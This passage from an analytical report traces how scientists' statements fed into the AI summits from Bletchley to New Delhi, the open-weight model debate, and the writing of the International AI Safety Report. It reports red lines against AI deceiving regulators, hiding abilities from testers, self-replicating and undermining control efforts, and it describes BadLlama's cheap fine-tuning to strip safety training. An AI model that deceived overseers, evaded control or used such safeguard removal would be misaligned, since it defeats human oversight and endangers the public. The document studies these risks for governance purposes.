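| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, including by creating new systems of similar or greater ability | Seoul ministers list replication "without explicit human approval or permission" among severe risks |
| Power seeking | A system that acts to increase its power and influence unduly | Nothing close |
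| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons convention | Seoul ministers list help with chemical or biological weapons among severe risks |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out cyberattacks on its own and cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | The Bletchley Declaration expresses concern about cybersecurity, four months before the Beijing meeting |
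| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines | Seoul ministers list deception as a way of evading human oversight |

The other four lines depend on the last one, because a reassuring test result means little if a model can hide its abilities from the people testing it.

Several of the lines are hard to apply because someone has to decide what counts as "unduly" or "substantially". Three of the lines also forbid an ability, so a system could cross them without doing any harm, and a regulator would need good tests to notice. The signatories knew this and wanted researchers to make the lines measurable before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories also proposed making a country's access to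 global markets depend on an international audit of its domestic rules, a means of enforcement that the Ditchley statement lacked.

No summit text has adopted the red lines as prohibitions. The words "without explicit human approval" appear in both the Beijing statement and the ministers' statement, a closer match than anything in the *Science* paper. The phrase could have reached officials in the ten weeks between the two statements, and people at the Beijing meeting had contacts in governments that endorsed the Seoul text. Officials could also have come up with the phrase themselves or taken it from model evaluators.

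The companies' promise at Seoul to stop in the extreme case comes closer to a red line in practice, though each company sets its own thresholds. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer that signed at Seoul, is the strongest possible example of the dialogue's direct influence. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists its chief executive, Zhang Peng, as a signatory of the Beijing statement in March. The dialogue may have made him more willing to sign again in May, or he may have taken part in both because he already held these views.

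On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which doesn't name them or report any promises. China later signed neither of the government texts at the Seoul summit.

The later summits moved further away from the idea. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi declaration. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". By then supporters of red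 lines had also turned to the United Nations. During the 80th session of the General Assembly, they launched a public call, the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, which more than 300 prominent figures backed.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

The third dialogue, in Venice on 5 to 8 September 2024, had no formal link to a summit, but its participants did address the series. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they credited the first two summits with the creation of AI safety institutes and asked states to fund the institutes properly and keep convening summits. They also thought states had to "go further than they do today", and proposed three things:

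1. An international body would bring national AI safety authorities together and get them to adopt minimum measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents and agreeing in advance what to do in an emergency.
2. Developers would have to make a safety case before deploying a model above a set level of capability. "Early-warning thresholds" would sit below the Beijing red lines, and a model that hadn't reached them would need only limited testing.
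3. New global funds would pay for independent research into verification, so that a state could check a developer's claims about safety and, eventually, another state's.

Verification is the topic most relevant to summits, because a government has little reason to accept a burdensome limit if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to it too. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible ways to check. They asked only for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research, instead of a third of research budgets as before.

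The text was well timed for the Paris summit, which was still five months away. The participants also presented it to policymakers in Venice, according to IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). Even so, at the Paris summit, governments did not create an emergency body or require safety cases. The summits continued, but France had agreed to host the Paris summit before the scientists met.

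The fourth dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 in Shanghai, just before China's World AI Conference and seven months before the New Delhi summit. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the three demands in the dialogue's statement: safety assurance from frontier developers, globally verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI has a stake in the statement, since its chief executive signed it. The statement differed from earlier ones mainly in its evidence. Earlier statements had treated loss of control largely as a future danger, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

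In Shanghai the scientists had higher-level political access than most researchers had at the AI summits. Before the conference, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. At the conference the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had helped host the dialogue, presented a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception and self-replication. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, so the dialogues' ideas may have reached an institution that could use them. But Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, also notes that it resembles the safety frameworks of developers elsewhere.

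Chinese scientists' international contacts may also have influenced the summit series more gradually. At the Paris summit, Chinese institutions introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to a small group of scientists who had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s, and includes the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley in that history. On this view, the scientists benefited at home from Bletchley at least as much as they contributed to it.

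The fifth dialogue met in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, two months after the New Delhi summit. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as hosts. The declaration isn't addressed to a summit. It focuses mainly on misuse by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, and treats loss of control as a further danger. The focus on misuse is politically shrewd, because the US and Chinese governments can both fear such people without trusting each other much.

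The signatories predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. In the full text, which Tsinghua University printed in both languages, they asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They wanted "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", which is more than any of the AI summits has produced. On biology, they called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for developers of open-weight models to remove the most dangerous material from their training data. They accepted that an open-weight release is irreversible and concentrated on what developers can do beforehand, which is more realistic than the Ditchley plan to shut down every copy. The Geneva summit is fourteen months after the London meeting, so a willing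 government would have time to take up one of these demands.

### The UK academies after Bletchley

The London dialogue met at the Royal Society. In 2023, the Royal Society had commented on the Bletchley summit in a joint statement with the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences. The four national academies, which cover fields from medicine to the humanities, issued the statement after the summit had ended, as the Royal Academy of Engineering states in its introduction to the text.

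The academies wanted governments to deal with both the immediate effects of AI on people's lives and livelihoods and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". They put more weight on the immediate effects, calling the longer-term risks important but writing that the near-term ones "must be addressed" because these could erode trust and slow the adoption of useful technology. They also argued that AI "is not solely a technical matter", so the humanities, social sciences and medicine should help decide how to govern it, and the public should be involved from the outset. This call for a wider conversation differed from the Ditchley statement, whose signatories were mostly computer scientists and had asked for new regulatory powers.

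In the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, issued after the Bletchley summit, the academies welcomed the progress made there and offered experts to help new national and international bodies look out for risks and respond to them. The offer also covered "future summits". The UK had just announced its AI Safety Institute, and South Korea and France were already preparing to host summits, so the institute and the hosts could have accepted the offer.

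It is difficult to tell whether anyone acted because of the statement, because the academies didn't propose a law, a budget or a threshold that a later text might have copied. The agenda widened as they wanted, with opportunities added at Seoul and the future of work at Paris, but the hosts had their own reasons for that. The academies could have written earlier. The academies of the G7 countries have published joint statements ahead of G7 summits since 2005.

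## The openness letter published during the Bletchley week

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit began, a group of researchers and technologists argued for wider access to AI models in an open letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The Ditchley scientists, a different group, called for mandatory registration and shutdown powers the same day. According to *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, coordinated the letter with Columbia University. The letter doesn't name an individual drafter, but Camille François of Columbia and Mark Surman of Mozilla head the list of signatories. François and colleagues date the effort to October 2023, so the drafting probably took a few weeks at most.

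### The argument

The signatories begin by conceding that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that others can deploy them without knowing what they are doing. But they argue that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that experience has repeatedly shown public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to treat tight proprietary control as the only protection against society-wide harm. They also warn that governments that rush into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation.

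They asked for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, to serve three purposes:

- a faster understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms, through independent research and shared knowledge
- more public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems
- lower barriers for newcomers who want to build AI responsibly

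The claim about scrutiny comes without an example. A week later, Surman and a co-author gave one in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), writing that open-source work had already caught critical bugs in tools that AI developers use. This is good evidence that scrutiny helps software, but weaker evidence that it helps models. When someone finds a bug in a program, its maintainers can publish a fix, and most users want to install it. If a model is found to be good at planning cyberattacks, the people who want that ability will keep the old copy. Outsiders who can study a model's weights may still find biases and security flaws that its developer missed, and they can design better safeguards for the next model.

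The claim about proprietary control is easier to accept, partly because few people held the opposite view. In their risk paper, released a week earlier, Bengio and Hinton also distrusted companies that kept their models to themselves, and wanted regulators to have access to the models. They and the letter's signatories disagreed about whether access should go to chosen inspectors or to everybody.

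Mozilla quoted the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had written that licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks". Narayanan signed the letter. A licence would cost a start-up a larger share of its budget than it would Google. It might also require a developer to control how customers use a model, which is impossible once anyone can download it.

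### Licensing and the quarrel among the pioneers

The letter mentions neither licensing nor the summit, though its organisers had both in mind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. The risk paper recommended that governments be ready to license the most dangerous systems, and the Ditchley scientists wanted registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives too. The summit's programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had listed licensing and open-source models as discussion topics since 16 October, so openness was on the agenda before the letter appeared. The letter may still have given defenders of open models something to cite when the subject came up.

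Mozilla was happier with the US government. The day before the letter appeared, President Biden signed an executive order that required the Department of Commerce to gather views on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. This was close to the open-minded inquiry the signatories wanted.

Meanwhile, some of the best-known people in AI were arguing online. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2023), on 25 October that sensationalist claims about human extinction would do serious harm. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes his interview with the *Australian Financial Review*, in which he went further and said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". Hinton replied that he had left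 Google to speak freely about the danger, which didn't fit the idea of an industry plot.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Ng. In a post directed at Hinton, Bengio and Russell, he wrote that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists, and that the real catastrophe would be a handful of companies controlling AI. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he accused Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and others of using safety as a pretext to seek regulation that favoured them. According to VentureBeat, he also thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried about existential risk, but wrong.

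Ng and LeCun had interests of their own. Ng ran an investment fund for AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away its Llama models. The Decoder suggested that Meta might earn money from services built around them. Politico, in a newsletter that OpenUK (2023) reproduced, listed OpenAI and Anthropic as favouring closed models, and Meta, Stability AI and EleutherAI as favouring open ones. Officials can learn little from a company's motives about whether its argument is right.

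Ng and LeCun both signed the letter, but it doesn't repeat their claim that the extinction debate is hype. The signatories took roughly the position that AI might cause a disaster and that openness would make one less likely, which allowed the letter to attract people who would never have endorsed LeCun's posts.

### Who signed

About 70 people had signed when the letter came out, according to the newsletter Dupple (2023). By 7 November Mozilla counted more than 1,500, and by March 2024 more than 1,800. The total stood at 1,821 in December 2025, so most of the support came within a week. Mozilla lists 82 signatories by name on the letter's main page. Sorted by the affiliations they gave, they fall into these groups:

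| Type of signatory | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and public research institutes | 18 | Deborah Raji (Berkeley), Bruce Schneier (Harvard's Berkman Center), Bruno Sportisse (Inria) |
| Companies and non-profits that develop or host open models | 12 | LeCun (Meta), Arthur Mensch (Mistral), Julien Chaumond (Hugging Face), Stella Biderman (EleutherAI) |
| Mozilla, including a fellow and its venture fund | 8 | Mark Surman, Mitchell Baker, Abeba Birhane |
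| Other companies and investors | 19 | Andrew Ng (AI Fund), Anjney Midha (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| Civil society, think tanks and open-source foundations | 15 | Amba Kak (AI Now), Jimmy Wales (Wikimedia), Corynne McSherry (Electronic Frontier Foundation) |
| Journalism and media | 3 | Maria Ressa (Rappler), a Nobel Peace Prize laureate |
| Serving ministers | 2 | Jean-Noël Barrot (France), Audrey Tang (Taiwan) |
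| Former politicians and officials | 2 | Felix Reda, Nicole Wong |
| No affiliation given | 3 | Victor Storchan |

About a quarter of the 82 signatories worked for Mozilla or for organisations that develop or host open models. Academics made up a little over a fifth, so the letter was less of a scientists' statement than the risk paper. Kak and Joy Buolamwini, both prominent critics of the technology industry, signed alongside Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. So did two researchers at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

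Barrot and Tang are unusual signatories for an open letter timed to a summit, because ministers generally have better ways to reach other governments. Taiwan was not among the countries at Bletchley, so a letter may have been one of Tang's few options. Barrot's government, however, took part in the summit and endorsed its declaration. Barrot was one of several French signatories close to the state. The others included Anne Bouverot, who later became President Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, and Mistral's Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022.

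This breadth made the letter less precise. The signatories say they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", which is the question a government would have to settle. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* acknowledged these differences again and noted that some people in the field favoured releasing models in stages. An official therefore couldn't cite the 1,821 signatories as opponents of restrictions on the most capable models. They had agreed that openness was valuable and that total secrecy was a mistake, and a minister could accept both points and still forbid a particular release.

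### Whether anyone can take a model back

The strongest objection to open release came up at the summit the next day, in a roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI. Its chair was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the Ditchley statement. The roundtable's summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), acknowledges that open models help research and transparency, but warns that nobody can withdraw one with dangerous capabilities after its release. A company that offers a closed model over the internet can correct a mistake by closing accounts, changing the model or switching it off, but a developer that has published the weights can do none of this to the copies on other people's computers.

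Yi recalled how much his generation of computer scientists had gained from Linux and BSD, two open-source operating systems, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. But he questioned whether the same approach could continue with large AI models, whose abilities are so uncertain.

A downloaded model's safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. In *BadLlama* (2023), released the same week as the letter, Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Llama 2 was probably too weak to help much with a serious attack, so the experiment showed only that safeguards wouldn't survive if a more dangerous model were released the same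 way.

The letter's reply is that closed technology is abused too. Surman and his co-author went further, writing that history showed proprietary technologies to be "just as likely to be abused". Even if they are right, the objection stands, because it concerns what a developer can do after discovering the abuse. Their call for "responsible release" is more useful, since developers can test models before publishing them and hold back the riskiest. But holding models back means accepting that some shouldn't be open, at least for a while.

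Three years later, Raffi Krikorian, another signatory and by then Mozilla's chief technology officer, made a better case in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* Krikorian (2026) argues that the power to revoke access comes from a company's contract with its customers, so it affects only them. He thinks the attackers people fear were never customers. Many of the strongest open models come from developers largely beyond the US government's reach, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hosts two million.

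His first point is doubtful. A criminal can open an ordinary account with a closed provider, but the provider can then detect the misuse and close the account. His point about foreign developers is stronger, because an attacker who can't download an American model may find a Chinese one nearly as good. This undermines restrictions by a single country but strengthens the case for an international agreement, which a summit could in principle produce. The two million existing models don't settle much, because their availability doesn't show whether the next, more capable model should also be released.

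### What the summit texts did with the question

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) doesn't mention open-source or open-weight models. In it, governments asked the developers of unusually powerful systems for safety testing and "context-appropriate transparency", whether or not they released their weights. The letter is very unlikely to have caused this omission, because it came out only the day before the declaration. The declaration doesn't favour the other side either, since it doesn't call for licensing or registration.

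The first day's roundtables discussed the matter more directly. The brief for one on national policy included licensing and open-source models, but neither appears in its published conclusions. The roundtable on science, chaired by the UK's chief scientific adviser, recommended debating open and closed release "but not too heatedly" and warned against the kind of concentrated power that the internet had produced. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had signed the openness letter, chaired the roundtable on AI's effects on society. Both camps therefore had a signatory chairing a roundtable, although Yi's subject was much closer to the dispute. Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-source organisation OpenUK, had called for her sector to have more say, and ITPro judged that her case had not prevailed.

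The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley discusses open-weight models at some length. Its first full edition, from January 2025, says they make research and innovation easier for people outside the largest companies, but that nobody can recall every copy. It emphasizes "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or an ordinary internet search. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had developed this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that existing research was insufficient to apply it to most kinds of misuse. Their co-authors included Narayanan, Biderman and several other signatories of the letter, so the letter's supporters may have influenced the report more through this paper than through the letter. The 2026 edition again discusses both benefits and risks,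 and adds that people can use open-weight models outside any environment that a developer monitors.

The Paris statement of February 2025 has the most favourable language on openness. In the copy published by the Digital Watch Observatory, governments list solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" among their guiding principles. They also want AI to be open as well as safe, and innovation to thrive while "avoiding market concentration". Openness and concentrated power were the letter's two main themes, and neither had featured in the Bletchley Declaration. The phrase about countries' frameworks still leaves each government free to restrict open models under its own laws.

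In Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chairwoman and a member of the summit's steering committee, claimed that there had been a "major shift". She thought Bletchley had framed open-source AI as a risk and Paris had recognised it as essential to safety. This exaggerates the contrast, because the Bletchley roundtables also acknowledged its benefits. But the official text did change, and funding followed. Baker cites Current AI, a public-interest partnership that started with $400 million and supports open-source development, and ROOST, a non-profit that makes safety tools freely available.

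The letter meets some of the criteria for having influenced the Paris summit: it came fifteen months earlier, its themes reappear in the summit's statement, and some of its signatories gained access to the host. Non-governmental organisations could also endorse the statement. The few that did included Hugging Face, Inria, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Institute for Advanced Study, each of which had a leader or researcher among the letter's signatories in 2023.

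The case for the letter's influence is much weaker when considering that the outcome may well have been likely anyway. France had Mistral, a national champion that offered open models, and strong reasons to oppose a market that American companies controlled. Barrot's signature suggests that the French government held this view before the letter could persuade it. The letter probably helped the French position look like an international movement, and introduced people who later worked on the summit together.

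On 19 November 2024 the organisers gathered researchers in San Francisco for an official preparatory event on openness and safety. François and colleagues promised that its results would "directly shape the agenda and actions" of the Paris summit. France had already fixed the agenda's five headings, so the results could have affected a sentence or a side project, but hardly the agenda. Mensch and the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, backed a later letter calling for AI public goods and more research into AI's social effects. Fortune (2025) reported it on 9 February, after the EU had approved the final wording.

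### The dispute in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the argument had moved from summits to Washington, where companies feared restrictions on open-weight models. A letter dated 24 July urged the US government not to over-restrict them. Krikorian counted 35 signatory companies, and Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The signatories repeated the 2023 argument that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see and that a few providers become single points of failure. OpenAI also signed, although Politico had placed it in the opposite camp during the Bletchley week.

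Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Three days later it published its own position, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights. Krikorian suspects commercial motives behind such warnings. By his figures, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4 percent of the money, and he says the loudest safety arguments came as models became cheap. But he also traces the dispute to Amodei's testimony to Congress in 2023, when open models were much weaker competitors.

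The effect of any restriction would depend partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months that December. Krikorian wrote in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed sharply over the previous year. These estimates average over many abilities, so the lag in a specific dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

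Both sides can cite the short lag between closed and open models. Supporters of openness can argue that withholding weights gains little time and greatly hinders researchers, while opponents can argue that a dangerous ability will be available without safeguards within months of first appearing in a closed model. Those months are useful if defenders use them, for instance to repair vulnerable software before attackers have the same tools, but preparing for a biological attack takes much longer.

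An agreement to lengthen the lag would need China's support. According to Krikorian, China uses open models to spread its technology around the world. It endorsed the Paris statement, which includes a favourable line on open models, and has little reason to give up an advantage that its rivals' own companies are defending.

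## How the International AI Safety Report is written to summit deadlines

The International AI Safety Report is the only scientific text that a summit commissioned. Researchers wrote the letters and consensus papers of the summit weeks on their own initiative. The report synthesizes existing research, including disagreements among researchers, without running new experiments or recommending policies. Governments wanted it for their meetings, so each full edition has come out within two weeks of a summit.

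### The commission from Bletchley

The UK government, as host of the Bletchley summit, issued the report's short mandate on 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, in *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The countries present agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The report was to summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed, but make no recommendations on policy or regulation. It had to appear "ahead of the next AI Safety Summit".

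The UK made most of the decisions itself. Its science department commissioned Yoshua Bengio as chair, and according to the UK government the other countries only "welcomed the UK's initiative". The UK also promised to provide the secretariat. Bengio had the standing for the job, with a Turing Award and a seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. But he was also a prominent member of one camp, and the project was supposed to represent the whole field. Nine days earlier he and Hinton had released the risk paper, and he had just co-convened the Ditchley meeting.

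The UK government published the working rules on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these rules, the first report would have two versions, one due in the second quarter of 2024 and the other in the fourth. The earlier date suited the Seoul summit, and the later one would have suited a French summit in late 2024, roughly when the UK had said at Bletchley that France would host. France settled on February 2025, and the full version came out at the end of January 2025.

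### From first draft to final wording

The rules and the later editions describe a process with roughly six steps:

1. Bengio decides what the report will cover and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat recruits them and advises him. It sits in the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and includes a few staff from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.
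2. Governments nominate the Expert Advisory Panel. For the first full edition, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each had one member.
3. The writers draft their sections. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists then read the early drafts.
4. The panel, the senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on a consolidated draft. The panel must meet at least twice for each report.
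5. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. If the panel can't agree, Bengio decides.
6. The panel sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Most of the experts named on the cover didn't draft the text. In the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), 33 of the 96 contributors sat on the panel and 32 were senior advisers. The other 31 were Bengio himself, a scientific lead, a lead writer and 28 members of the writing group.

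Bengio makes the final decisions on the report's content and wording, and no government can block a sentence. In the UN's climate panel, which partly inspired the rules, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The report's process is therefore faster, and a government that dislikes a finding can do little more than have its nominee's objection printed.

The UK government claims on its web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is too strong, because government nominees commented on drafts, and several were officials, including some from the US Department of Commerce and the prime minister's office of the United Arab Emirates. Staff at a British government institute coordinated the edits. Fourteen companies also reviewed the text, including Anthropic, Google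 DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Bengio and the writers were independent in the sense that they could reject changes any of these reviewers wanted.

Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to *International AI Safety Report*, a UK government notice listing the members. In July 2025, when planning for the second edition was ending, Australia's seat still had no nominee.

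Bengio kept private-sector input out of the interim report of May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel worked for Sony. The writers still relied heavily on what companies published about their own models, and they marked these sources with an asterisk in the reference list. Bengio then invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the full edition. Zhipu AI reviewed that edition but not the next one, which OpenAI reviewed for the first time. The Royal Society and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed both editions, so the British academies and defenders of openness could influence the text.

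### Disagreement without recommendations

Bengio recruited well beyond his own camp. The senior advisers include Hinton, Russell and Yao, but also Arvind Narayanan and Marietje Schaake, who signed the openness letter. Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the "marginal risk" test for open models, is in the writing group. Yann LeCun has not been a writer, adviser or panel member for any edition. People who regard the debate about superhuman AI as hype are therefore less well represented than people who worry about concentrated power.

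The rules require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. In practice, the writers often set the competing views side by side. The 2025 edition records that some experts think loss of control is implausible within the next several years, some think it is likely, and others consider it a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. It similarly states that AI progress in the coming months and years "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid".

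This is probably an accurate picture of the field, but it's of limited use to a minister, who learns that experts disagree but not how many hold each view. The interim report better explained why they disagree, tracing many of the differences to expectations about what society will do about the risks, how well those measures will work and how fast AI will improve. Experts who agree about the technology may therefore still disagree about the danger because they expect different things of governments.

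Little dissent from the panel appears in the published reports. The interim report ends with members' differing views, beginning with those of Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and could leave the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. He also asked for more on education, democratic processes and the range of possible regulation. The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 editions show no section for differing views. The panel may have agreed more easily by then, or its members may have found it more useful to argue for changes to the draft than to publish objections.

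The ban on policy recommendations is hard to keep. The interim report ends with a mild recommendation, arguing that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks. The 2025 edition is more careful. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for proof may be unprepared when the harm occurs. It then mentions two kinds of arrangement that might ease the dilemma, which amount to if-then commitments and something close to safety cases.

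Bengio and his co-authors had called for both in their *Science* paper, published three days after the interim report. Bengio therefore gave governments a neutral summary of the evidence and a list of demands in the same week. He kept the two texts formally separate, and the interim report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the chair's views. But even without making recommendations, such a report can bring an idea to officials' attention by describing it as a possible solution.

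### Five publications in under two years

| Publication | Date | Experts | Evidence cut-off | Next summit | Days before it opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | Not stated | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 4 |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | Writing ended 5 December 2024 | Paris, 10 February 2025 | 12 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Over 100 involved in the series | Not stated | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 124 |
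| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Over 100 involved in the series | Not stated | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 83 |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | Evidence published before December 2025 | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 13 |

No later edition or update seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025), a page last revised in June, still lists two updates since January 2025. Bengio has become co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, which produced a preliminary report in July 2026, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

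The interim report had the shortest schedule. It came out six and a half months after Bletchley and fifteen weeks after the UK issued the rules. Its reference list includes a *Nature* paper, published on 8 May 2024, about AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structure of molecules. At least some of the text was therefore still changing nine days before the report came out.

In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio acknowledged that, because it was written in a hurry, it left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". Partly for lack of time, the report was restricted to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks. This excluded the specialised systems that screen job applicants or recommend medical treatments, which can also do serious harm. The report also didn't discuss the advantages and disadvantages of open-source models in detail,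 though researchers had quarrelled about them at Bletchley six months earlier. Bengio wanted the next edition to cover AI's environmental impact and the "AI Divide" between countries in more depth.

The full edition fixed much of this. It added a section on open-weight models and more than doubled in length, with the conclusion moving from page 83 to page 214. But a longer text with more reviewers needs more time between the last draft and publication, which created a different problem.

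### The o3 results

Writing of the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model it had not yet released. The results were far better than any earlier model's on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some tests, o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts.

Bengio added a two-page chair's note before the key findings rather than reopen the text, although publication was still almost six weeks away. The note also mentions R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, so he must have been working on the note in the last nine days before publication.

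Bengio explained in the note that developers had mostly improved their models by using more computing power to train them. OpenAI's results suggested that a model could also overcome earlier limitations by using more computing power while working on a problem, for instance to write out intermediate steps or improve its own answer. This method, called inference scaling, makes each answer more expensive, but R1 suggested that the cost could fall. Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach.

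The rest of the edition was unchanged, except for small daggers in the key findings and summary that refer readers from statements about capabilities and the pace of progress to the note. The risk chapters have no new assessments, so a reader who turned straight to the one on cyberattacks would have found a judgement based on weaker models. Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the writers finished, and said this might affect subjects including cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use.

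Bengio wrote the note in the first person, probably without the rounds of comments that the main text had gone through. His authority over the report's wording entitled him to add it, but the most newsworthy passage in a synthesis by 96 experts was largely one man's reading of a company's announcement. He pointed out that there was no public information yet about what o3 could do outside tests.

The damage was limited because the International AI Safety Report had already covered the underlying trend. Its summary described inference scaling as a new way of improving models and reported expert-level results in some tests of science and programming. OpenAI had shown that the method worked better than many of the report's writers expected.

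The summit was only partly responsible for this, because companies would have made new announcements after any closing date Bengio chose. R1, for example, came out a month after o3. Without a fixed date, though, he could have taken a few more weeks, let the writers revise the affected chapters and sent these back to the panel. The Paris summit opened on 10 February, so a second round of review with members in 30 countries would have been very hard to fit in. The UK government did not add translated summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish to its page until 18 February, a week after the summit had ended.

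### Why the Key Updates were introduced

Bengio responded by publishing Key Updates, short reports between full editions on the developments that matter most. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) wrote that one report a year could not keep up with a field where significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece for the newsletter Transformer, Bengio and the lead writers of the 2026 edition, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, presented this first update as a way to give policymakers timely evidence without lowering the report's standards.

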